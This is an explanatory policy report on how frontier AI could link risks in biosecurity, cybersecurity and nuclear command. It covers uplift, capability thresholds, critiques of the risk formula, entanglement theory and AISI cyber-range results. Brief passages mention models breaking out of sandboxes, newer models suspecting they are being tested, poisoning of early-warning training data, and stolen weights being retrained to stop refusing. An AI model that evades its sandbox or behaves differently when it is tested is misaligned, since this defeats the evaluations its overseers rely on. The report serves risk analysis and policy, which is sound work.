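# How AI risks in biosecurity, cybersecurity and nuclear command affect one another

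## The three fields and the ways their risks can meet

Biosecurity, cybersecurity and nuclear command all deal with harm that could spread far beyond where it starts. Biosecurity covers measures to prevent, detect and respond to the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous biological agents. Cybersecurity protects computers, networks and the services that run on them. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect an attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems available at a given time, is relevant to all three because coding, planning and scientific reasoning are useful in more than one field. Whether trouble in one field makes another more dangerous depends on how each field works.

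### What a biological attack requires

An attacker has to choose a biological agent, obtain it, produce it in a harmful form, keep it effective and release it, all without being discovered. Failure at any one step usually ends the attempt. As a rough model, the chance of success is the product p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ, where each p is the chance of completing a step once the earlier ones are done. Doubling a low p doubles the product, but raising a p that is already 0.9 can increase the product by at most a ninth. After a release, the damage depends on how soon doctors notice and how well public health services respond.

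The effect of AI on these risks depends on which step it helps with and whether that step was the hard one. Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people perform a task with AI than with the tools they had before. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Convergence* argues that large language models let many more people reach hazardous information and so lower the competence an attacker needs. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) is more guarded, saying that AI speeds up some parts of the work and lowers informational barriers "even as experimental constraints remain significant". The second account seems safer to rely on, because laboratory work needs practical skill, equipment and materials, and written advice replaces only some of that.

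AI companies set their own capability thresholds along this chain, which are levels of AI ability, defined in advance, at which stated safeguards are required. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for an earlier pair of its Claude models defines two. At CB-1, a model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. At CB-2, a model would functionally replace rare expert talent, which Anthropic regards as the limiting factor in developing novel weapons.

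The same skills help defenders, who can use AI to read outbreak data sooner or search for treatments, so restricting them also hinders defensive work. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the filters on Anthropic's most capable generally available model block most biology research tasks, and organisations with legitimate work must apply for a less restricted version.

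### What a serious cyber attack requires

Cyber attackers also work through a chain of steps. They study the target, find a weakness in its software or its staff, build a way to take advantage of it (an "exploit"), get in, extend their access from machine to machine and reach a system whose failure would cause harm. They must evade the defenders throughout. Most intrusions never reach a power grid or a hospital's essential equipment, and doing lasting damage there can require knowledge of the machinery as well as the network.

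AI can help at nearly every stage of a cyber attack. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short guide for policymakers, describes AI tools that cut the time, cost and expertise needed for steps from reconnaissance to exploit development. Because most of a cyber attack happens on computers, a model with the right tools can carry out a step itself, whereas in laboratory biology it mostly advises a person.

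In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, on the obstacles that remain between a test result and a real attack. These are the safeguards and monitoring on the model, the need to gain initial access to the target, and security teams who may be watching. Mathur doubts that they would meaningfully stop an attack. Much depends on the target, since a neglected network may have nobody watching it.

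AI also helps defenders. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Help Net Security that successive rounds of work with Claude had left fewer and subtler bugs to find in the Firefox browser. But finding a flaw doesn't protect anyone until the fix is installed on the affected machines, and old systems often don't get fixes. Cyberattacks can also cause disruption far beyond their original target. The Federation of American Scientists cites NotPetya, malicious software that spread automatically between connected systems, as an example.

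### How a nuclear launch decision works

Nuclear command has to meet two competing demands. The weapons must work if the proper authority orders their use, and they must never be used otherwise, so the decision not to launch also has to go right. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to arrive, and a missile from a nearby submarine takes much less. A state that wants to be able to fire before impact has to complete five stages in that time.

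Nuclear command begins with warning of an attack. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust, and ground radars detect the missile later in its flight. The United States looks for confirmation from both because a single fault is unlikely to fool two such different sensors. AI could sort this data faster and find fainter signals, but it would also give an adversary something new to attack. The Federation of American Scientists describes how an adversary could poison the data used to train early-warning models, with effects that may stay hidden until a crisis, or feed corrupted sensor data to a system already in use.

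In the next stage, assessment, officers judge whether the signal is real, how large the attack is and where it came from. They consider the political situation too, since a strange radar track can mean something different during a war than in a quiet month. AI could combine intelligence from many sources at this stage, but an opponent could flood the same tools with misleading material to draw attention away from what matters. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is a particular worry when an officer has a few minutes and the machine's answer looks precise.

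The decision to use nuclear weapons belongs to a political leader. In the United States, only the president can order their use, usually after a hurried conference with advisers. Even with a human making the choice, software might draft options or estimate their results, and so influence which options looked feasible or urgent. Faster assessment might give a leader extra minutes, but fear of an opponent's faster systems might reduce the time for checking, an effect known as decision compression. The Federation of American Scientists finds few, if any, real cases of AI-supported decisions in nuclear or near-nuclear settings that could be used to validate such a system. Outsiders also have difficulty verifying a government's promise that a human remains in control.

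If the leader decides to launch, staff turn the decision into a coded order that crews can authenticate. AI seems to have little to add at this stage, because the procedure needs to be fixed and checkable. The concern is that someone could forge an order or stop a real one.

Communication then carries the order to missile crews, submarines and bombers over several separate routes, some of which must survive an attack already under way. Where those routes also serve conventional forces, nuclear and conventional systems are entangled, meaning that they share equipment, networks or targets, so an act against one affects the other. An intruder who only wanted to disrupt conventional operations could alarm the people responsible for nuclear ones.

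AI can also raise nuclear danger without touching any of these stages. The Future of Life Institute points to AI-generated disinformation that feeds a crisis, and to surveillance good enough to weaken deterrence, since a state may feel pressure to use its hidden forces early if it fears they can be found. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Multi-domain escalation risk*, Wilfred Wan of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute argues that experts have focused too narrowly on AI inside NC3, and that the entanglement of conventional and nuclear missions is arguably the greater concern. He cites Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025, which he says damaged more than 40 Russian strategic bombers. Ukraine was fighting a conventional war, but the aircraft were part of Russia's nuclear forces. Wan thinks the outcome could have been far worse if Moscow had seen the attack as a deliberate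 Western attempt to undermine those forces.

### How capable frontier AI is at the end of 2026

The strongest models can now complete long, expert software tasks on their own, while their abilities in biology are substantial but have changed less abruptly. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent scorecard, with 65. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke through AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 attempts, though a setup error had started it further inside than the testers intended. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would manage this, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In biology, SecureBio's independent *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the same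 model highly capable but saw mixed changes "rather than a distinct step change". Anthropic judges that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, remains below the CB-2 threshold. The blogger thezvi agrees in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but complains that nobody has said what result would cross it. AI also speeds up its own development, and thezvi cites an estimate by the evaluation group METR that research inside Anthropic runs about 1.9 times as fast with AI. All these results need some caution because the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic show more signs of suspecting a test than their predecessors did, which makes their behaviour elsewhere harder to predict. Nuclear command has no comparable score, and the capability categories in OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

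### Separate fields and the idea of "AI convergence"

The people who work on these dangers have mostly worked apart, for sensible reasons. Verifying warhead numbers requires different training, and often a different security clearance, from inspecting a laboratory or repairing a company's servers. The law is divided in the same way. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and several arms-control agreements cover nuclear weapons and materials. The Biological Weapons Convention bans biological weapons, while health ministries handle much of the protection against disease. No equivalent treaty bans cyber weapons, and private companies own and defend many of the networks.

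This arrangement suited dangers that the Federation of American Scientists describes as comparatively well characterised and physically bounded. It suits general-purpose AI models poorly, because a single company's product may concern a health ministry, a cyber agency and a defence ministry at once, and none of the three may be responsible for the product as a whole. International talks have the same gaps. Wan, writing for the Global Challenges Foundation, finds that discussions of nuclear weapons, cyber operations and outer space remain siloed.

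The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that makes grants and advises American policymakers on emerging technology, uses the term "AI convergence" for the way AI's dual-use nature can amplify the dual-use nature of biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber technologies. Dual-use technologies can serve both helpful and harmful ends. The institute writes that the phenomenon "has come to be known" by this name. It distinguishes convergence "by technology" from convergence "by security environment" but defines neither, and then discusses AI's effect on each field separately.

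The institute later funded and joined a project of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank that atomic scientists founded in 1945. The project brought the separate communities together in workshops and led to *Converging Risks*, published in May 2026. Unlike the earlier work, *Converging Risks* emphasizes that risk arises from interactions among AI tools, institutions and infrastructure, and that a weakness in one field can meet a new capability from another. The federation says that the views in the report are its authors' own, but the two works share funding and represent one developing line of thought more than two independent findings.

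### Four kinds of interaction

"Convergence" tells a policymaker that risks are coming together without saying how. Four mechanisms are worth separating, because they call for different remedies.

A common cause is one change that raises risk in several fields at once. For example, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI assessment that rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity and "High" in biology and chemistry, so its release matters to both fields. The effects can differ in size. Both of OpenAI's Astra models completed a network test that the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt, but SecureBio saw no such jump in biology. A new model may therefore be a common cause, but its effect on each field still has to be measured.

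In a cascade, an event in one field makes an event in another more likely. For instance, an intruder enters a network that carries missile-warning data, and officers no longer know whether to trust the data on their screens. This can happen even if the intruder alters nothing. The Federation of American Scientists observes that even the suspicion that someone has compromised an AI-enabled intelligence system can have effects of its own. A cascade needs a path between the fields, such as a shared network or a commander who interprets one event in light of the other.

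Shared defence means that one measure protects several fields. For example, preventing the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that encode its abilities, keeps both its biological and its cyber skills from thieves. Anthropic's products are a partial example. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the two are the same underlying model and that Fable has strong safeguards in both biology and cybersecurity. Separate programmes vet outside organisations for Mythos, one for the life sciences and one for cyber, so some of the work is still divided by field. The drawback of a shared defence is that its failure is also shared, since a single theft of the weights would expose both fields.

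The last mechanism is competition for staff, money and attention. For example, an agency with one team of AI testers might put off a biology evaluation to deal with a cyber emergency. Protection in one field then weakens because the people who provide it are busy in the other, even though nothing technical connects the two dangers. According to Engadget, AISI spent five months building the network that the Astra models then broke through, which suggests how much work a single serious test can take.

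### Interaction and coincidence

Two risks interact only if one changes the likelihood or severity of the other, or if a third factor changes both. A laboratory accident and a false missile alarm, for example, might happen in the same year by chance and be unrelated.

An example with invented numbers shows why a shared cause matters. Suppose a biological attack and a major cyber attack each have a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year. If they are independent, the chance of both is 1 per cent of 1 per cent, or 0.01 per cent. Suppose instead that neither can happen unless a dangerous model becomes widely available, which has a 10 per cent chance, and that each attack then independently has a 10 per cent chance. Each attack still has a 1 per cent chance overall, but the chance of both is 10 per cent × 10 per cent × 10 per cent, or 0.1 per cent, ten times the earlier figure. Two analysts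 who studied the fields separately could each estimate their own risk correctly and still badly underestimate the chance of both attacks in the same year.

Either mechanism can raise the joint chance of two events. To tell them apart, an analyst has to ask what would have happened to the second risk if the first event had never occurred. In the invented example, preventing the cyber attack would do nothing to prevent the biological one, because the model that made both possible would still be available. In a cascade, stopping the intrusion would remove the extra nuclear danger it caused.

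## Models of how risk spreads between fields

A government that has to divide money between laboratories, computer networks and warning systems needs some way of comparing their risks. American security agencies often start from a product:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

FEMA's *Definition of Risk*, a training page from the US disaster agency, presents the formula combining threat, vulnerability and consequence as a widely used approach. The Federation of American Scientists builds *Converging Risks* around it. The federation uses "threat" to mean the actors who might cause harm, with their intentions and capabilities. "Vulnerability" means weaknesses in equipment, institutions or the way people work with machines, and "consequence" means the resulting harm. The formula is most useful for finding the factor that is easiest to change. For example, polio vaccination sharply reduced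 both people's vulnerability and the spread of the virus without eradicating it. In the nuclear field, hotlines made governments less likely to misread each other, and treaties that capped arsenals put some limit on the consequences of a war.

### Where the risk formula fails

The federation treats the formula as a rule of thumb and cites one of its critics, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox. Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, examined the methods American agencies used to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorists. In that setting the factors are numbers: the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the loss if it does. One of his objections is that the factors are correlated. For any two quantities that vary,

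average of (T × V) = (average T × average V) + covariance of T and V

where the covariance is positive if the two tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. An analyst who multiplies the averages leaves out the last term.

Multiplying the average chance of an attack by its average chance of success can misstate the risk when the two chances are correlated. Suppose, as an invented example, that both are 0.1 in half of all years and 0.9 in the other half. Each averages 0.5, so the formula gives a yearly risk of 0.25, but the true risk is the average of 0.01 and 0.81, which is 0.41. If one chance is instead 0.9 whenever the other is 0.1, the formula still gives 0.25, but the true risk is 0.09. A second target where both chances stay at 0.4 has a risk of 0.16. The formula ranks the first target above the second in both cases, although in the latter case the second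 target is nearly twice as risky. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, consider such reversals enough to disprove the claim that the formula is a sound guide to spending.

General-purpose AI makes threat and vulnerability more likely to rise together, because the same model might help an intruder and also run inside the hospital or ministry that the intruder attacks. Losses can also be linked. A failure of hospital computers kills more people during an epidemic than at other times, so losses from the failure and the epidemic cannot be estimated separately and then added.

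Cox's other main objection is that attackers adapt. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) contrasts terrorists, who may choose another city if the first one strengthens its buildings, with natural hazards such as earthquakes, which don't respond to defences. An analysis that ignores this difference overstates the value of a defence if attackers switch targets, and understates it if the defence persuades them to give up.

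Brown and Cox (2011) work through a hypothetical case in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either plan, if it succeeds, kills a million people when nobody has prepared for it. The defender can prepare heavily against one plan, cutting deaths from it to 100,000, or partly against both, cutting deaths from either to 200,000. On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the defender should prepare heavily against B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work, he will use B in 60 per cent of cases and turn to A in the other 40. Preparing heavily against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the effort saves 576,000. The defender's mistake was to use his own probabilities to predict a decision the attacker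 would make with better information.

Cox instead prefers a two-level model, in which the defender works out the attacker's best reply to each possible defence and then chooses a defence with those replies in mind. The National Research Council thought this approach promising but found that such methods could not yet handle realistically complex problems.

The formula also fits deliberate attacks better than accidents. The federation suggests splitting threat into intent multiplied by capability. Taken literally, this sets the risk of any unintended event at zero, including a nuclear war that began with a misread radar signal. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) avoids the term "threat modelling" for a similar reason, since some AI risks involve no clear threat actor. The federation counts capability as part of threat, but a more capable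 attacker is also more likely to succeed, so an analyst who takes numbers from both versions of the formula may count one improvement in AI twice.

The National Research Council concluded that the three factors seemed appropriate for breaking down a problem and organising information, but that nobody had shown the department's methods to be reliable enough to support decisions, except on natural disasters. Both conclusions still seem right. The three factors help an analyst notice what a new AI model might change, but a minister can't use a score that multiplies them to decide whether to spend the next million on biology or cyber defence.

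### A common cause in numbers

Correlation between fields causes an error similar to the one caused by correlation between factors. In the earlier example, two attacks both needed the same dangerous model, and a shared cause like this can raise the chance of a double disaster. We can extend the example to three fields, again with invented numbers, while keeping each field's average risk the same.

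Suppose biology, cyber and nuclear command each have a chance p = 1 per cent of disaster in any year. If the fields are independent, the chance of two or more disasters in the same year is 3p²(1 − p) + p³, or about 0.030 per cent. Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance each year of a jump in AI capability. Each field's chance of disaster is 4 per cent in a year with a jump and 0.25 per cent in a year without one. Each field's average chance is still 1 per cent, because 0.2 × 4 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 1.

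| Yearly chance | Independent fields | Shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Disaster in any given field | 1% | 1% |
| At least one disaster | 2.97% | 2.90% |
| Two or more disasters | 0.030% | 0.095% |
| Disaster in all three | 0.0001% | 0.0013% |

Years with two or more disasters become about three times as common, while years with at least one become slightly rarer. This is because the expected number of disasters stays the same, but more of them fall in the same years.

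Some reserves are shared between fields, such as emergency funds, hospital capacity and the small number of people who can test an advanced model. If these reserves are only large enough for one emergency at a time, they will fall short more often than planners would expect from separate estimates for each field. Planners in a single field would not notice the problem.

In this example, about 98 per cent of the years with several disasters are years with a capability jump, so early knowledge of a jump would help planners in all three fields a good deal. A disaster in one field is also a warning, because after it the chance of a disaster in a second named field in the same year is 3.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. The chance is higher because the first disaster makes it more likely that a capability jump has happened that year, not because risk has spread between the fields.

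The size of this effect depends on the size of the jump. If the jump raised each field's chance of disaster to only 2 per cent, from 0.75 per cent in other years, two or more disasters would occur in 0.037 per cent of years, about a quarter more often than if the fields were independent. The example also assumes that the jump affects all three fields equally, but the latest models appear to have advanced much further in cyber operations than in biology. A real common cause may therefore be weaker than the one in the example, even if it greatly affects cyber risk.

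### From cyber to nuclear

Entanglement theory, which began as a theory about conventional war, is the most developed account of a cascade between the fields. *Entanglement*, a volume from Carnegie, an American foreign-policy think tank, uses the term for three things: missiles and aircraft that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, nuclear and conventional forces that share bases or support, and non-nuclear weapons that can threaten nuclear forces or their command systems. James Acton, who helps direct Carnegie's nuclear programme, has done much of the work on command systems. His *Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018) pointed out that non-nuclear weapons can increasingly reach satellites and other shared equipment far from any likely battlefield.

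A year later, Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, gave four reasons why the danger was growing. Anti-satellite, cyber and precision weapons were improving. American nuclear command relied more and more on equipment that conventional forces also used, and cost-cutting after the Cold War had left it with fewer backups. China, Russia and the United States were all developing plans for conventional war that included strikes on an enemy's command systems. A state that disabled a satellite to hamper its opponent's conventional forces might also damage nuclear command unintentionally, which Acton calls an "incidental attack".

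The cyber route starts with a crisis between two nuclear-armed states, in which each has strong reasons to spy on the other's military networks. Those reasons may be purely defensive, because spying could reveal launch preparations that satellites would miss.

*Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes three ways in which a state could be misled by foreign software it finds in a network connected to its nuclear forces. Software meant for spying could look like a weapon. Malicious software aimed at a conventional system could spread further than its makers intended. Or a third country could be responsible, and the victim could blame its opponent in the crisis. Keeping nuclear and conventional networks apart is difficult because every nuclear-armed state except Britain has delivery systems that can carry both kinds of weapon.

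Most cyber attacks need preparatory work inside the target network, and, according to *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), the victim's operators often can't distinguish that work from espionage. Finding out which it is takes time that leaders may not have. Even if operators prove that the software only collects data, someone could use the same opening to send in something worse until engineers find and close it. Acton gives an example of hasty blame from February 1998, when the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq. Officials discovered intruders in American military networks and assumed that Iraq was responsible, but the intruders were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

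The last stage is the response. In the extreme case, a government that expects to lose its nuclear weapons uses some of them first. Acton thinks limited use, meant to frighten the opponent into backing down, is more likely than an attempt to disarm it. A government might also respond in lesser but still dangerous ways, such as dispersing its mobile missiles, issuing nuclear threats or giving lower-ranking officers the authority to launch. Some states might remove the electronic locks on their weapons in peacetime, for fear that an enemy could hack the locks and block an authorised launch.

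The United States is less worried about losing its arsenal, but *Escalation through Entanglement* describes two other mechanisms that could apply to it. One is "misinterpreted warning". If Washington wrongly believed that Russia was attacking the US early-warning system, it might conclude that Russia was trying to weaken American missile defences before a nuclear strike. The other is the "damage-limitation window". A state that plans to limit its losses in a nuclear war by destroying enemy weapons may feel pressure to act before attacks on its command systems make that impossible.

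This cascade could start without an intrusion. A government that believes its opponent could attack its networks undetected may blame the opponent when a worn-out component fails. This is one reason advances in AI could affect nuclear risk before anyone uses them against nuclear command, because a well-publicised test result might be enough to make an ordinary fault look suspicious. But the same advances might help operators find out more quickly what is in their network and who put it there.

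Kroenig and Massa (2021), in *Are Dual-Capable Weapon Systems Destabilizing?*, reject much of entanglement theory. They object that its proponents describe pressures and spirals without explaining why a leader would choose to launch. They argue that "use it or lose it" is a false dilemma, because leaders nearly always have other options and a deliberate nuclear attack is rarely better than those. They also find no case in the Cold War, the 1991 Gulf War or the India-Pakistan rivalry in which the use of dual-capable weapons, or threats to them, led a government to choose nuclear escalation.

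This evidence counts heavily against any claim that attacks on shared systems usually lead to nuclear use. Russia's restraint after Ukrainian drones damaged its strategic bombers in 2025 is further evidence against that claim. These cases are much weaker evidence against a small chance of nuclear use in an unusual crisis, because nuclear powers have seldom fought each other directly and none of the cases centered on an intruder in a warning network. Acton also considers a cyber "kill switch" for an enemy's nuclear command fanciful, and thinks an attacker could hope for a "pause button" at most. The remaining disagreement is largely about how frightened leaders reason, which researchers have tried to study with war games because there are so few historical cases.

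### From cyber to biology

An intruder could raise biological risk by stealing an AI model, attacking a laboratory or health agency, or interfering with checks on synthetic DNA orders.

The theft of model weights is the route most specific to frontier AI. The weights are computer files, and anyone who copies them can run the model outside its developer's monitoring and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy. For the theft to end in a biological attack, the thief must get into a well-defended company, remove very large files without being stopped and obtain enough hardware to run the model. Someone who wants to cause an outbreak must then get access to the model and complete the laboratory work that advice can't replace.

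The people best able to steal the weights are probably not those the model would help most. A state intelligence service has the best chance of breaking into a leading AI company, but a state that wants biological weapons can already employ experienced scientists. A small group with little expertise has more to gain from the model but much less chance of stealing it. The most worrying version of this cascade therefore seems to require the thief to sell, leak or lose the weights. Theft also adds little danger if anyone can already download a model that is nearly as good at biology, so the extra risk depends on how much better the stolen model is than the best open one.

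A cyberattack on a laboratory could cause harm even if AI gave no help with the biology. Laboratories that work with dangerous agents use computers to control entry, track stocks and run safety equipment. A computer failure could weaken some of those protections, but physical barriers and trained staff would still help prevent a release, and the more likely results are a closed building and lost research. A cyberattack on a public health agency might matter more. If it delayed test results or hid an unusual cluster of cases, an outbreak unrelated to the attack could spread further before anyone responded.

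DNA order screening is a different kind of weak point. Many companies that make DNA for researchers compare each order with lists of dangerous sequences and verify the customer. This is one of the few places where a private firm can stop an attack before the attacker has any material. If an intruder corrupted the screening system, biological risk would rise without anyone learning any new biology, and the company might not notice for some time. Separate records and human review of doubtful orders would make such a failure easier to catch.

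In the risk formula, stolen model weights would raise the threat, broken screening would increase vulnerability and a disabled health agency would worsen the consequences. A large improvement in AI hacking could therefore raise all three factors together, in which case multiplying their averages would underestimate the risk. But there is little evidence that any of this would lead to an attack. No publicly known biological attack has begun with a network intrusion, and the case for this cascade is based mostly on what an intruder could reach.

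### From biology to nuclear

If an unfamiliar disease appeared near military bases while two nuclear powers were close to war, leaders might feel they had to act on a guess about its origin, and they could easily blame an opponent who already seemed hostile. Early cases of a natural outbreak, a laboratory accident and a deliberate release can look much the same. Scientists may need months to establish the origin, and sometimes they never agree, as the long dispute over Covid-19 shows. False stories about the source, which AI makes easy to produce, would add to the confusion.

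Whether a non-nuclear attack leads to a nuclear response depends partly on doctrine, and American policy has for years left that response open for some attacks. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that kept their non-proliferation commitments, but reserved the right to adjust the promise if the biological threat grew. The 2018 review said that the "extreme circumstances" in which the United States might consider nuclear use could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks, such as those on civilian populations or infrastructure, or on nuclear forces and their command and warning systems. Acton highlights the mention of command systems, which also connects the doctrine to cyberattacks. The 2022 review referred more narrowly to deterring a small range of high-consequence attacks.

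None of these documents commits the United States to a nuclear response to an outbreak. The vagueness is meant to deter attacks, and it may. But deterrence requires the victim to know who attacked, and mistaking a natural epidemic for an attack could cause a nuclear crisis. Acton has called the threat of nuclear retaliation for non-nuclear attacks on command systems disproportionate, and warned that adversaries may dismiss it as a bluff.

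Illness could also affect nuclear forces directly. Submarine crews live in sealed quarters for weeks, and missile officers work in small teams that need special training and clearance. If many of them fell ill, a government might raise the readiness of its remaining forces to show that it could still retaliate, and its opponent might mistake this for preparations to attack. The Covid-19 pandemic was a partial test, since it infected service members in several nuclear-armed states without any visible nuclear crisis, but it didn't coincide with a major war between them.

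This cascade is less dangerous than the cyber route because it is slower. An epidemic unfolds over days and weeks, so a leader can wait for evidence, which is impossible when missiles appear to be in flight. A contagious disease also tends to spread back to the country that released it, which gives a government some reason to doubt that its opponent would have released one.

The link from biology to nuclear command appears to be the least studied of the three pairs. Kroenig and Massa list more than a dozen works on conventional weapons and nuclear escalation alone. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a study by the American defence think tank CNAS, divides the subject of AI and nuclear weapons into command systems, the nuclear balance and entanglement with conventional forces, with no category for disease. Experts may have overlooked the link, or they may have considered it and thought it unlikely.

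### Normal accidents and high reliability

Any of these cascades could begin with an ordinary fault, and scholars disagree about how far good organisation can stop faults from spreading. The sociologist Charles Perrow set out the pessimistic view, known as normal accident theory, in 1984. He argued that serious accidents are to be expected in systems where parts interact in ways their operators didn't foresee (complexity) and each failure leads to the next before anyone can diagnose or contain it (tight coupling). Several small faults can then combine into a disaster even if nobody has been careless. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the theory against the history of American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* and found enough close calls to side largely with Perrow.

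High-reliability theory grew out of studies of aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants, which do dangerous work every day with few disasters. Its supporters say these organisations have few disasters because they train constantly, keep backups, investigate small errors and let the person closest to a problem stop the work.

The two schools differ most sharply over backups. If two warning sensors each give a false alarm once in a thousand checks and fail independently, both will give one at the same time once in a million checks. If one AI program interprets the data from both, a fault in the program can cause a false alarm on both at once, and the rate of joint false alarms may be closer to one in a thousand. A high-reliability theorist would tell the organisation to keep the two channels separate and test them often. Followers of Perrow would reply that backups add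 complexity and hidden connections, and that people who trust a backup take less care. CNAS similarly counts the degree to which an AI system becomes a single point of failure among three main factors in nuclear risk. The other two are the role of humans and the balance between attack and defence.

A long record without a disaster doesn't show which theory is right, because it might reflect skill or luck. The Federation of American Scientists sees value in both theories but doubts that the safety practices used on aircraft carriers will transfer easily to AI. Many separate organisations build and use AI systems, which often run at speeds that leave people little time to intervene, and the people in charge may be unable to see why a system behaved as it did. Better performance can also increase automation bias, the tendency to trust automated systems too much.

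Perrow's second property, tight coupling, also helps explain why the fields differ. Missile warning is very tightly coupled, and malicious software can cross the world within hours, as NotPetya did. Disease usually leaves more time to notice and correct a mistake. Measures that add time, such as a manual fallback or a rule that no single signal can change alert levels, therefore make sense under either theory. But they are hard to defend in a budget because they look like waste in years when nothing goes wrong.

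### Links that lower risk

Connections between the fields can also reduce danger. Acton notes that the danger of incidental attacks on command systems would fall if cyber defence improved relative to offence. CNAS recommends spending on AI-enabled cyber and space defences partly because a satellite or network that can survive an attack is a less tempting target. Faster ways of tracing an outbreak would help doctors and would also make leaders less likely to accuse someone wrongly in a crisis.

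Entanglement might sometimes prevent war. Kroenig and Massa believe that dual-use systems may, on balance, strengthen stability. A general willing to destroy a purely conventional satellite, for example, might spare one that also carries nuclear warnings. That only works if the general knows what the satellite does, and Acton's simplest proposal is to make militaries more aware of such risks before a war. Other remedies have drawbacks. NATO could plan fewer strikes on Russian command systems if it kept larger forces near the Baltic states, but Russia would regard those forces as a provocation.

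Information can deter attackers too. If the attacker in Brown and Cox's example can research both plans thoroughly, there is a 28 per cent chance that he finds neither would work and gives up. With poorer information he would have attacked anyway. A defender with strong protections may therefore do better to let adversaries know the protections exist, even if it keeps the details secret.

### Whether "convergence" can be tested

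Some routes between the fields are specific enough to investigate, but a general claim that risks are "converging" is hard to disprove, because trouble in two fields at once seems to confirm it and a decade without trouble can always be attributed to luck. Kroenig and Massa criticize entanglement theory for its vague mechanisms, and their criticism applies at least as much to the Future of Life Institute's undefined forms of convergence. Chin finds the same weakness in discussions of AI catastrophe generally, which seldom trace the steps from a present capability to an eventual harm.

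The term has had practical uses, such as helping the Federation of American Scientists bring more than 300 people from different specialties to its workshops. A loose idea can be enough to start a conversation, but deciding which programme to fund requires a more precise one.

Chin proposes describing each path to harm as a hazard, an event and a consequence. For biological weapons, the hazard is a model with relevant abilities, the event is a release and the consequence is mass illness and death. This is clearer than "convergence", but it can still miss links between fields. Chin classes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as linear and first-order, with a single malicious user and a direct path to harm, which doesn't describe an outbreak that sets off a nuclear crisis.

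Even a precise claim about a link can be hard to test. An analyst might claim, for example, that the theft of a leading model's weights would double the chance of a biological attack over the next five years, but nobody could check the whole claim directly. The National Research Council quotes JASON, a group of scientists that advises the Pentagon, as saying that "it is simply not possible to validate" predictive models of rare events that have never occurred. JASON advised working on smaller pieces that people can test. One such piece is whether the stolen model would help a novice more than the best free model does. If careful trials found no difference, the claim about theft would be much weaker. The cyber-nuclear claim would also be weaker if governments repeatedly found intruders in their warning networks during crises and left their nuclear forces as they were.

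## Tests of AI capability in cyber operations and biology

Researchers can test AI models to check whether a single advance in AI raises dangerous abilities in more than one field. They have published results in cyber operations and biology, sometimes for the same model, and the recent gains are much larger in cyber operations. Some of that gap reflects a real difference between the fields, and some comes from how researchers design the tests.

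### Simulated attacks on company networks

AISI tests models on "ranges", which are simulated networks where a model can attempt a whole attack without harming anyone. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

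A month later AISI had results showing that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos version also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. Cooling Tower focuses on the computers that run industrial equipment, but the earlier version had got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems. Ten attempts are too few for precise comparisons. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10, and about 26 to 88 per cent for 6.

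These early ranges had no defenders, and setting off an alert carried no penalty for the model. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

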